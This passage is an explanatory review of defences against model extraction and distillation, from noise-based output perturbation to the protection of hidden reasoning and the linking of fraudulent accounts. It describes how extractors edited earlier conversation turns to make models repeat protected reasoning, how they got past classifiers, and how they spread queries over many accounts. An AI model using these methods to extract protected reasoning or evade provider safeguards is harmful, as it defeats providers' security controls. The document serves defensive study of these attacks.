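Any efficient observational defence must therefore flag covert learners at almost the same rate as benign clients who send random queries. If it flagged 1% of those clients and 60% of covert learners, anyone could run it on a list of queries and use its verdict to guess whether the list was random, which the LPN assumption rules out. So a defence that lets these benign clients through lets the extractors through as well. Karchmer proved that, under a strong version of the LPN assumption, no efficient observational defence with a basic form of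 completeness can be sound for models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute. The strong version says that LPN is hard even for algorithms whose running time grows as 2^(*n*^*c*), for some constant *c* between 0 and 1. The extractor doesn't need to know how the defence works or adapt its queries to earlier answers.

Decision trees suit this because efficient algorithms can learn them from chosen queries, but researchers believe they are hard to learn from random examples. Canetti and Karchmer also gave covert algorithms for learning noisy parity functions and for finding small groups of input bits whose parity agrees unusually often with a model's answers.

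A large enough neural network can compute any of these decision trees, so if the assumption holds, nobody can prove soundness for every network of that size. But the theorem doesn't show that anyone can covertly extract a particular large network, such as one trained to recognise birds, and no covert algorithm in these papers applies to such a network.

The results also depend on the kind of query. In Canetti and Karchmer's algorithm for decision trees, the ordinary queries are uniformly random strings of bits. Karchmer extended the technique to some other distributions with independent features, but only for models that depend on very few features, on the order of ten out of a thousand. Photographs don't fit these distributions, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent. A bird classifier could also reject random noise without affecting its customers.

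A polynomial number of queries can be very large in practice. A fixed query budget could stop a covert learner that needed more queries than the budget allowed, but the defence would lose completeness if benign clients needed as many.

Researchers have found few new covert algorithms since 2021. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may be because the definition is strict and computational assumptions are needed. The paper explains that the original model needs these assumptions because, if a class of models is easy to learn from random examples, an extractor can send random queries and has nothing to hide. The paper's own algorithms avoid the assumptions, but they learn from remote quantum data, so they don't extend Karchmer's theorem to ordinary prediction services.

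*Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) relaxed the definition by spreading the queries over several servers. Even if all the servers but one pool what they have seen, they learn no more than they could from random examples. The algorithm works for functions that combine a limited number of parities. A provider that examines each account separately is in a similar position to one of these servers, and sees less than the colluding group.

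Under these results, a defence can be provably secure only if the model is hard to learn from ordinary queries and there is no covert way to learn it. None of the theorems shows that a trained image classifier or language model meets both conditions.

Canetti and Karchmer also considered an observer who changes the answers. A learner who already has some correct examples can hide them among its queries as checks. An observer who can't recognise the checks can't reliably falsify only the other answers, so the learner either obtains a good copy or notices the tampering and gives up. A service could still defeat this learner by altering everyone's answers, if benign clients could tolerate the changes.

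### Noise that averages out

The simplest way to alter answers is to add random noise. Suppose a service would return a probability of 0.70 for a picture, but adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to each answer. A client who sends the picture five times might receive 0.83, 0.62, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.71. The average is 0.696, which is much closer to 0.70 than most of the individual answers.

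Averaging *m* independent answers to the same query reduces the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.10/√*m*, which is 0.01 after 100 repetitions and 0.001 after 10,000. A benign client who asks once gets the full error, while an extractor can repeat the query 100 times for 15 cents, at $1.50 per thousand queries.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) reports the cost of extracting linear classifiers that divide inputs into two classes. On Amazon's service, the queries needed to extract most of them would have cost $0.09 without a defence and $3.65 with one that randomised answers without regard to the data. The defence made extraction about 40 times as expensive, but it was still cheap.

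A service can store its answers and return the same one whenever a query is repeated, but an extractor can get around this by sending similar queries instead of identical ones. Training a surrogate on many similar pictures effectively averages their answers, so independent errors cancel out.

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, developed a framework for measuring how much different kinds of noise help. They compare the cost of copying a model with the cost of building an equally good one from independently collected data:

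attack strength = (observations needed × price of each) / (queries needed × price of each)

An attack strength above 1 means that copying takes fewer queries. Defence strength inverts the fraction that defines attack strength, using the number of queries needed while the defence is running. Wang and colleagues call an attack or a defence potent if its strength grows without limit as the extractor demands an increasingly accurate copy.

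Three exact answers completely reveal a linear function of two inputs, as with the lender's model. Someone who measures the same relationship in the world, with random errors of variance 1, needs roughly 100 observations for a mean squared error of 0.01 and 10,000 for an error of 0.0001. If queries and observations cost the same, the attack strength rises from about 33 to about 3,300 and keeps rising as the allowed error shrinks, so the attack is potent.

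A defence's utility loss is the average squared difference between the true answers and the altered ones. Wang and colleagues compare defences that have the same utility loss by the error of the extractor's copy, which they call the privacy level. They calculate it for the extractor's best strategy within a stated set and the model that is hardest to copy within a stated class.

One of their theorems is about an extractor who uses nearest neighbours, a method that predicts each answer by averaging the answers to the most similar queries. The model must change smoothly with its inputs. With *n* queries, *d* inputs and a utility loss of *U*, the error of the copy shrinks at least as fast as *n*^(−2/*d*) without a defence and in proportion to (*U*/*n*)^(2/(*d*+2)) with independent noise. If the service adds the same constant to every answer, the error stays near *U*. For two inputs and a utility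 loss of 0.01, leaving out constant factors, the formulas give:

| Queries | No defence | Independent noise | Same constant added to every answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

No defence with the same utility loss can be more than a constant factor better against this extractor than adding the constant. This result has limited use, because the extractor still copies the model plus the constant, which is what customers pay for. Anyone with a few correct answers could also work out the constant and subtract it.

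To harm extractors more than customers, a service needs a privacy level higher than its utility loss. Its errors must therefore depend on the queries and form a pattern that the surrogate will learn as part of the model. Wang and colleagues designed such a defence, Order Disguise, against extractors who fit polynomials. It uses the whole batch of queries to choose errors that make the answers resemble those of a more complicated polynomial than the true one. The extractor fits that polynomial, which is badly wrong on new inputs.

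The defences were tested on the function (2*x* − 1)² with between 20 and 500 queries. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough for a perfect copy, and independent noise helped little. Order Disguise was the only defence whose privacy level exceeded its utility loss. However, in the test that varied the number of queries, its errors were about as large as the answers, which few customers would accept.

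Order Disguise works because the service knows how the extractor will learn. A service that doesn't know this can instead add noise that stays correlated over many answers. Averaging *n* answers leaves 1/*n* of the noise variance if the noise is independent, but about *n*^−γ if it has long-range correlation, where γ is between 0 and 1. For 10,000 queries and a γ of 0.2, 16% of the variance remains instead of 0.01%. The fraction still falls towards zero as the extractor sends more queries.

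Wang and colleagues also protected a hate-speech classifier trained on about 160,000 labelled sentences. Without a defence, making a copy with 90% of the original's performance cost about $10, at one cent per query. Randomly shuffling some of the returned probabilities hardly hindered the extractor. A defence called Misleading Shift, which pushes every answer towards the most common class among the queries, worked much better. The resulting copies put nearly every sentence in the same class.

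Customers receive the same shifted answers. Suppose a comment has a 60% probability of being toxic and the service multiplies the weight of "normal" by *e*, or about 2.72. The returned probability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 2.72), or 36%, so a website that removes comments above 50% would keep it. The extractors in the experiment trained on the shifted answers without trying to correct them.

All these theorems assume that benign clients and extractors send the same kind of queries. This is useful because it covers extractors whom the detectors miss because they send ordinary pictures. It also means that the service can't limit its errors to the answers it gives extractors.

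### Hiding the decision boundary

In *BDPL*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) confined the errors to queries near the decision boundary, where many extractors concentrate theirs. Their method is for models with two classes, such as spam filters. The owner chooses a distance Δ, and the service treats every input closer than Δ to the boundary as sensitive.

The service usually has no formula for the boundary of a neural network, so it moves the input by Δ in each direction along every feature and checks whether the label changes. This takes two extra predictions per feature. A census record with 109 features needs 218, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 300,000, which makes the method hard to use for image classifiers.

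For a sensitive query, the service returns the true label with probability

*p* = ½ + √(*e*^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2*e*^ε)

and the wrong label otherwise. The owner chooses ε, with smaller values giving more protection. At ε = 0 the answer is a coin toss, at 1 it is correct 84% of the time, and at 2 it is correct 94% of the time. The formula ensures that when an extractor sees the answers to two sensitive queries, the odds that the true labels match are never higher than *e*^ε to 1 or lower than 1 to *e*^ε. For ε = 1, two matching answers mean a 73% chance that the true labels match too. BDPL also stores its answers, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

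Zheng and colleagues conclude that an extractor can't find the boundary within the sensitive zone, however many queries it sends. But their definition compares only two answers at a time. If an extractor sends 100 slightly different inputs from one side of the boundary and ε is 1, about 84 of the labels will be correct, and the majority label shows which side the inputs are on. The stored answers don't prevent this because no query is repeated. Most ordinary pictures lie far from the boundary, so an extractor that uses them receives mostly correct labels anyway.

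*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) applies a similar idea to services that predict costs and then recommend the best decision. The service alters decisions near a boundary, and the paper proves a minimum expected error for a certain kind of attacker. This minimum never falls as the service alters its decisions more. The paper leaves to future work the case of attackers who take the defence into account.

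### Answers that can't be separated again

In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) assumed an extractor who knows the defence, can reproduce it and can repeat queries without limit. Such an extractor can average random noise away, so they considered only defences that alter a given answer the same way every time. To limit the damage to customers, they also required that the most likely class never change and that the absolute changes to the probabilities in an answer add up to no more than a chosen limit.

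Their first version, ModelGuard-W, looks for the permitted answer that would mislead a surrogate most if the extractor trained on it directly. The second, ModelGuard-S, returns the same answer for a group of similar predictions. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and a client sends four pictures of cats:

| True answer (cat, dog) | Returned answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | The list for cats is empty, so the service stores this answer |
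| 70%, 30% | 80%, 20% | The difference from the stored answer is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| 55%, 45% | 55%, 45% | The difference is 0.5, so the service stores a second answer |
| 66%, 34% | 80%, 20% | The difference from the first stored answer is 0.28 |

The second stored answer is closer to the last picture, with a difference of 0.22, but ModelGuard-S always returns the first stored answer within the limit. If it returned the closest one instead, a client who had sent the last picture earlier and now sent it again would see the answer change, and would learn that the true probabilities lie between the two stored answers.

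An extractor can't separate predictions that produce the same returned answer, even by repeating the query. Tang and colleagues proved a lower limit on the error of any attempt to recover the true probabilities:

expected squared error ≥ (*M*/2π*e*) × *e*^(2*h*/*M*)

Here *M* is the number of probabilities and *h* is their conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the extractor remains about them after seeing the returned answers. For a single probability equally likely to be anywhere between 70% and 90%, the formula gives a minimum typical error of 4.8 percentage points. The best guess, 80%, has a typical error of 5.8 points. Chen and colleagues use the same limit in their analysis of QUEEN.

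The experiments included extractors who tried to reconstruct the true probabilities. The most effective method usually relied on a large table of possible answers and their altered versions. The figures are the surrogates' accuracies, with a limit of 1.0 on the changes to each answer:

| Original's task | Original | No defence | ModelGuard-W, answers used as received | ModelGuard-W, best attack | ModelGuard-S, best attack | Labels only, best attack |
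|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General objects (Caltech) | 85.7% | 83.0% | 56.0% | 80.8% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| Birds (CUBS) | 82.2% | 71.3% | 32.1% | 67.7% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR100 | 75.1% | 66.0% | 53.1% | 62.5% | 59.7% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR10 | 93.7% | 87.9% | 75.1% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

ModelGuard-W looked very strong against extractors who used its answers as given, but the best attack recovered most of the accuracy that the defence had removed. Three older defences did even worse. On Caltech, the best surrogate under each of them came within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy of the surrogate made without a defence.

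ModelGuard-S resisted these attacks, but its probabilities were still about as useful to extractors as labels alone. The defence lowered the best surrogate's accuracy by nearly 16 percentage points for birds and 2.5 for CIFAR10. Its advantage over returning only labels is that customers still get approximate probabilities. The mathematical limit doesn't prevent a surrogate from learning from the labels, which ModelGuard-S deliberately leaves correct.

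### What a practical claim has to specify

A security guarantee for a real service would have to specify the class of models it covers, the distribution of queries, and the limits on the attacker. Karchmer's theorem specifies all three, but a provider can't extend it from decision trees to a network trained on photographs just because both are classifiers. The result for nearest neighbours also doesn't automatically cover an attacker who trains a neural network.

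For language models, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing the attacker by a query budget, a data budget and an interface profile. The data budget is the number of different prompts the attacker has, which may be much smaller than the number of queries. The interface profile covers what a client can send, how the provider processes the answer, and what the provider returns. For example, some services let a client write the beginning of the model's answer, but Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6.

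Libon and colleagues applied this to antidistillation sampling, a defence that changes a language model's choice of words to make its answers worse training material. They gave the extractor 5,231 mathematics problems and one query for each, as in the original evaluation. Ordinary cleaning of the collected text, without extra queries or knowledge of the defence, raised the student's accuracy well above the figure originally reported. The original evaluation had fixed the number of queries but had not considered what an extractor might do with the answers.

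*DistillGuard* (2026) tested defences that paraphrase a language model's correct answers, and found that they gave almost no protection against distillation. The paper stresses that this doesn't prove effective defences of this kind are impossible, since the experiments used teachers and students from the same family of models and only one level of attacker.

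## Restricting what may follow what in a conversation with a language model

A paraphrased answer must still contain what the customer asked for, and a student model can learn from that. But many language models also write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and a provider can hide this text and still give the answer. OpenAI calls the hidden text protected reasoning. To protect it, the provider must also control what a client does in later turns of the conversation, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic began to restrict those turns.

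### What the reasoning adds to an answer

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, describes how the company's Claude models restate a problem, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon the attempts that fail. Its example is a request for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The reasoning consists of three divisions:

- 1,071 = 2 × 462 + 147
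- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21, the last remainder before zero. That number alone doesn't show the method, so a student trained only on answers would need many examples to find a method that fits. A student trained on the reasoning can instead imitate three divisions, each much easier than the whole problem.

For a problem this short, the final answer usually explains the method anyway. The difference matters more for harder work. When a programmer asks for a bug fix, the answer may show only the corrected lines, while the reasoning also covers the causes the model considered, how it tested them and why it ruled most of them out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) gives this extra information as the reason for protecting the reasoning. The reasoning can also be much longer than the answer. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and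 a 300-token answer, withholding the reasoning removes 94% of the text a student could imitate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts copying from reasoning among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation in its briefing *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured how much a student model gains from training on another model's full reasoning. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in October 2026, a student trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries of reasoning scored 71.8%. The benchmark has 500 real problems from public software projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that a set of tests passes. The student trained on full reasoning left 98 problems unsolved, about 30% fewer than the 141 left by the student trained on summaries.

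OpenAI asked whether a student model that learns from a teacher model's harmless work also gets better at attacking computer systems. It trained students on the teacher's coding and defensive security work, starting each run from the same pre-trained model. The baseline training data was what customers normally see: the final responses, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's interactions with its tools. OpenAI then measured how much more cyber capability a student gained when it was also trained on the teacher's exact reasoning.

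The students first learned to imitate the material through supervised fine-tuning. They then had a small amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the students with exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks after fine-tuning, and they kept their advantage after reinforcement learning when they could use more computation for each answer.

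OpenAI chose a demanding baseline, since it includes everything an extractor could collect without obtaining the reasoning. A comparison with student models trained only on final answers would probably have shown a larger gap. But both companies have a commercial interest in withholding reasoning, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments with the same secret material, though they could run similar ones with models whose reasoning is public.

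O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to replacing the reasoning with a summary because developers pay for these tokens and need them to notice when an automated process is going wrong. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a compromise called PART, in which a small model rewrites the reasoning, removing self-talk and reordering the intermediate conclusions. People should still be able to follow the result, but a student model trained on it should learn less. The paper reports that this consistently disrupted distillation in its experiments. Whichever version the customer sees, the model may still need its original reasoning later in the conversation.

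### Why earlier reasoning comes back

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so to continue a conversation through an API, the client's software resends the whole conversation with each new message. This includes the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and the list of tools the model may use, such as a program that opens files.

The model also needs its earlier reasoning, especially when it uses tools. Suppose it is looking for a bug and calls a tool to open a file. It stops partway through its response, and the client's software opens the file and sends the contents in a new request. Without its earlier reasoning, the model would have no record of why it opened the file.

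Each response from Anthropic contains one or more thinking blocks, and each block holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that only Anthropic's servers can read. The client may also see a summary written by a different model, but no setting returns the original text. The client's software sends the blocks back with the next request, and the server decrypts them for the model.

This hides the reasoning from the client but not from the model, which has to read it and could repeat it in an answer. A client who can change the rest of the conversation can therefore influence what the model does with its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that clients were exploiting this by editing the parts of the conversation that precede a thinking block. It calls such edits a common and publicly documented technique in large distillation campaigns, although ordinary developers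 make them too.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign against the same target. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July. The operators manipulated interactions with the model so that it reproduced protected reasoning. They didn't break the encryption, enter a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. Better encryption wouldn't have helped, because the service itself decrypted the reasoning for the model, which then included it in its output.

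The problem resembles the one Carlini and colleagues found with logit bias and log-probabilities. Editing a conversation and returning earlier reasoning to a model are both useful, but together they can expose something that neither would expose alone. Anthropic responded by restricting the combination. A client can still edit the conversation if the model no longer sees the affected reasoning, or send the reasoning back if the conversation before it stays the same.

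### How preserved thinking works

Anthropic calls the restriction preserved thinking. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons about a request. The service encrypts the reasoning and returns it in a thinking block with a signature, a string of characters that lets the service recognise the block later.
2. The client's software sends the block back with its next request, along with the system prompt, the tools and the earlier messages.
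3. The service checks that the model now answering may read the block. For some models, it also checks that the block came from the same account or a linked one.
4. It uses the signature to check that the system prompt, the tools and every message before the block are the same as when the model wrote it.
5. If the block passes, the service decrypts it for the model.
6. If the conversation has changed, the service rejects the whole request with an error. A developer can choose instead to have the service remove the block and all later thinking blocks, and answer without them.

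A block that fails because of the model or the account doesn't cause an error. The service just drops it and continues.

Anthropic tells developers not to try to interpret the signature, but cryptographers have a standard way to make such a check, called a message authentication code. The service would put a secret key *k*, the preceding conversation and the reasoning into a function that returns a short tag:

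*t* = MAC(*k*, conversation, reasoning)

When the block came back, the service would recompute the tag from the conversation it had just received. If even one character had changed, the new tag would almost certainly differ from the old one, and a client without the key couldn't work out a matching tag. The service wouldn't have to store the conversation, because the tag would travel with the block.

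The comparison is exact, so changing a date or deleting a reminder counts as an edit even if the meaning of the conversation stays the same. When a client supplies a picture or document through a web address, Anthropic compares the file's contents. The client can therefore give a new address for the same file, but the check fails if an unchanged address now returns a different screenshot.

Each thinking block also records the one before it. A client can therefore remove the oldest blocks from a conversation, but if it removes one from the middle, every later block fails.

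### A conversation with and without an edit

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test. The model reasons about the request, producing block 1, and asks which file contains the test. The developer names the file. The model reasons again, producing block 2, and suggests a fix. In a third message, the developer asks whether the same bug could affect other tests.

The third request contains the system prompt, the tools, the developer's three messages, the model's two answers and both thinking blocks. If the developer's software has changed nothing, the service finds the same system prompt, tools and first message before block 1 as when the model wrote it. Before block 2, it finds the same material followed by the same first answer and the same file name. Both blocks pass, so the model can read all its earlier reasoning. Its reasoning about the new question goes into block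 3.

If the software replaces the file name in the second message before sending the third, block 1 still passes because nothing before it has changed. Block 2 fails because the model wrote it after reading the original file name. By default, the service then returns an error that identifies block 2 instead of an answer.

If the developer has chosen to drop such blocks, the model answers based on the edited conversation and block 1. Its input still includes the correction it suggested earlier, but not the reasoning behind it. The service identifies the dropped block in its response to the developer.

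Other changes to the third request would have had these results:

| Change | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | Passes |
| A different limit on the length of the answer | Passes | Passes |
| A different file name in the second message | Passes | Fails |
| A new time of day in the system prompt | Fails | Fails |
| An additional ordinary tool | Fails | Fails |
| Removal of block 1 | Absent | Passes |

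Some developers change the start of a conversation for innocent reasons. For example, they put the time of day in the system prompt to tell the model when each request is made. Their software then changes the prompt with every request, which invalidates all the reasoning so far. Anthropic lets them add the new information at the end instead, in a message with the authority of a system prompt, so that what came before stays the same.

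A developer may want to replace old messages in a long conversation with a summary to save space. The check allows this if the developer removes the thinking blocks along with the old messages, or if Anthropic's own service makes the summary. It doesn't allow a client to rewrite the old messages and keep the reasoning that followed them.

A client learns nothing about the reasoning from the errors, because whether a block passes depends on whether the client has changed the conversation and which model and account it is using, all of which it already knows. The check is similar to the simulatable auditor that Kenthapadi and colleagues described for databases, in that the user could have predicted the auditor's refusals.

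### Which models and accounts can read a block

The check on edits would be much weaker if a client could pass reasoning from a well-protected model to an older one. An extractor could then prompt the older model to repeat the text, which might be easier than getting it from the original model. Anthropic therefore limits the transfer of reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

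In general, a client can move up to a more capable model and keep the reasoning, but loses it when moving down. A conversation that switches from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 keeps its reasoning, for example, while the reverse switch loses it. The table shows the rules for six models on Anthropic's own API. A new account is one that a client created on or after 31 August 2026:

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Accounts subject to the check on edits | Only the same or a linked account can use it | Other models that can read it |
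|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | New | Yes | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | New | Yes | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | New | No | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | New | No | Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | All | Yes | Mythos 5.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes | Fable 5.2 |

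If somebody publishes or steals a transcript, the link to an account makes it harder for others to get at any private information in the encrypted reasoning. The link also prevents an extractor from collecting transcripts with one account and moving them to another after Anthropic closes the first. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation, so colleagues in one company can still share a conversation.

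Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. This meant established customers didn't have to change their software immediately. But on four of the six models, the check doesn't affect an extractor who had an account before the end of August. On the other two, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applied the check to everyone.

OpenAI introduced similar rules with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI's API links protected reasoning to the conversation that produced it and drops the reasoning that follows an edited message. Older OpenAI models with weaker safeguards can't read these two models' reasoning. OpenAI also limits the reuse of reasoning between sessions and organisations.

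### Screening requests for reasoning

Preserved thinking doesn't restrict what a client adds at the end of a conversation. A client can leave the earlier turns intact and still write a new message that tries to make the model include its reasoning in the answer. The check also doesn't cover reasoning the model writes for the current request, because no earlier block is involved. The companies therefore need the model to refuse such requests, or another program to detect them.

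Anthropic uses two classifiers to detect requests that try, directly or indirectly, to make a model reveal its full reasoning, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Teams inside and outside Anthropic tried to get past the classifiers, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found. On several models, a refused request comes back with the label "reasoning_extraction", so developers can see why it was refused.

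OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract reasoning, and it runs classifiers on both requests and answers. As O'Shei describes, the classifiers also examine the text that a model writes for a tool before this text reaches the client. If the client's software runs a search for the model, for example, the client can see the search terms just as it can see an answer. A filter that checked only answers would miss any reasoning in those terms.

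Classifiers are less predictable than a check for edits, because they have to judge what a request is for. Someone who asks a model to explain how it solved an equation may want to learn the method or may be collecting training data, and the wording can be the same in either case. Anthropic advises developers to read the summaries in the thinking blocks instead of asking the model to include its reasoning in the answer.

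A classifier's refusals can also reveal information that errors from the edit check don't. If a filter that reads answers blocks one, the client may conclude that the model itself had complied. An extractor can use such clues to adapt, so testing a classifier against a fixed list of old attacks is a poor way to predict how long it will remain effective.

### What the companies measured

OpenAI tested its changes with adaptive red-teaming, meaning simulated attacks that change in response to the defence. The attacks were automated and had no access to the inside of the models. OpenAI combined the results of six attacking models and reported the average share of attacks that succeeded:

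| Target | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 270-fold |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 25-fold |

Reasoning from earlier requests used to be by far the easier target and is now the harder one, as one would expect from a rule that limits how a client can reuse earlier reasoning. But OpenAI changed the model, its training, the classifiers and the API rules between the two tests, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

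The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% also overstates the difference for an extractor who can choose which reasoning to target. Suppose someone wants 10,000 pieces of reasoning and each successful attack yields one. Against GPT-6 Astra, the better target was earlier reasoning, which took about 18,500 attempts at a 54.0% success rate. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, the better target is current reasoning, which takes about 1.1 million attempts at 0.9%. The work has grown by a factor of 60, assuming both kinds of attempt take the same effort.

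That is still a large increase, and it hinders distillation more than it would many other kinds of misuse. A person looking for one dangerous instruction may need only one success, but someone training a student needs thousands of examples, which gives the provider many opportunities to notice the failures and close the accounts. But an average over six attackers can hide an approach that works much better than the rest, and a skilled human team might find one that none of the automated attackers found.

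Anthropic measured real activity on its own platform and said in October 2026 that the number of reasoning tokens taken by distillers had fallen by 90% to 99%, as The Straits Times reported in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also described its safeguards against distillation as roughly as robust as those that keep Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

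The fall in extracted tokens reflects several measures together, as Anthropic had restricted the movement of reasoning, added the classifiers and sped up its bans of coordinated accounts. The check on edited conversations then covered only new accounts, so it can't explain any reduction among older ones. Fewer tokens could mean that attempts were failing more often, that banned extractors were making fewer attempts, or that some had moved to another provider.

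The count also includes only the extracted tokens that Anthropic detects. If distillers had become better at hiding, it would have fallen even if the safeguards hadn't improved and distillers were taking as much as before. KultureGeek notes that independent auditors haven't checked the figure.

OpenAI's test avoids this difficulty because OpenAI knows the protected reasoning and can check whether an attacker recovered it. Anthropic's count, however, covers people who had a real reason to copy its models and paid to do so.

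Both figures concern only reasoning. An extractor can still collect final answers and train a student on them without using any thinking blocks. Clients can also still request summaries. The student that Anthropic trained on summaries solved 359 programming problems, although part of that ability may have come from the model it started from. Preserved thinking doesn't limit how many ordinary questions a client may ask, so even if the reasoning were perfectly protected, the provider would still depend on query budgets and the detection of suspicious accounts to protect everything else.

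Anthropic also says that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new safeguards. Its 90% to 99% figure therefore describes the first weeks of use against campaigns that had relied on older methods. Extractors who lost their usual method in September had little time to look for another by mid-October.

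## Treating many accounts as one client

Final answers don't include an encrypted block that a service could check, so protecting them still depends on counting and analysing queries. Most of the budgets, detectors and running totals described so far track each account separately. That works only if each client has one account, but the companies accused of copying language models in 2026 allegedly used thousands at a time.

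### Small numbers per account

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A programmer could reach this number in a few days, because a coding assistant sends a new request every time it opens a file or runs a test.

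The number of exchanges per account varied widely. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts to make 3.4 million of the exchanges, so those accounts averaged at least 3,400 each.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed a larger, later campaign to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. It involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. On the busiest day, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges. Alibaba used other accounts on other days, and one pool alone had nearly 5,000, so the campaign averaged at most about 30,000 exchanges per account. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) describes an earlier letter to US senators in which Anthropic counted about 25,000 Alibaba accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If all of these also took part in the later campaign, the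 average was nearer 6,000.

OpenAI found far fewer requests per account in July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests that used an extraction pattern, from over 4,000 users in two days. The table compares these cases with three others from Anthropic's September report. The averages are approximate, and OpenAI's count leaves out any other requests the same users made.

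| Campaign | Days | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 10 | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 45 | 29 million | 25,000 | 1,160 | 26 |
| Xiaomi | 20 | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, customers' requests | 10 | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
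| OpenAI's case | 2 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

If every account had kept to the average, a limit of 100 exchanges a day for each account would have affected only the accounts in the first two rows. Alibaba could have stayed within this limit on its busiest day by using 30,000 accounts, not many more than Anthropic had counted in June. No provider could set a limit low enough to stop accounts that sent two suspicious requests a day.

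### Finding the links

To apply a limit to the client, the provider first has to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic and US government agencies have described several signals they look for, and each can also have an innocent cause:

| Signal | What the provider sees | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Several accounts use the same card | A company pays for its staff |
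| Timing | Accounts start, stop or change models together | Colleagues keep the same hours |
| Network | Accounts connect from the same addresses | A university shares one connection |
| Request metadata | Requests carry the same technical details | Many people use the same program |
| Prompt structure | Long instructions recur with small changes | Developers copied a public template |
| Sudden full volume | A new account immediately runs at its limit | A business has moved from another provider |

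In February, Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as if a program were dividing the work among them. Anthropic used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. In Moonshot's campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic traced the third campaign to MiniMax through request metadata and infrastructure details, and the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

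Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose the odds that the same client runs two randomly chosen accounts are 1 to 100,000. The provider finds that both accounts use the same network, which is 50 times as common among pairs with one owner as among unrelated pairs. They also send the same long instructions (200 times as common), and their traffic rises and falls together (30 times as common). If these similarities are independent, the odds become

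(50 × 200 × 30)/100,000 = 3,

or 3 to 1 in favour of a single client, a probability of 75%. The instructions alone would have raised the probability to only 0.2%.

But the similarities often aren't independent. Two unrelated companies may have hired the same contractor, who installed the same program on the same hosting service and set it to run at the same hour. All three similarities then have one cause, and multiplying them makes the accounts look far more suspicious than they are.

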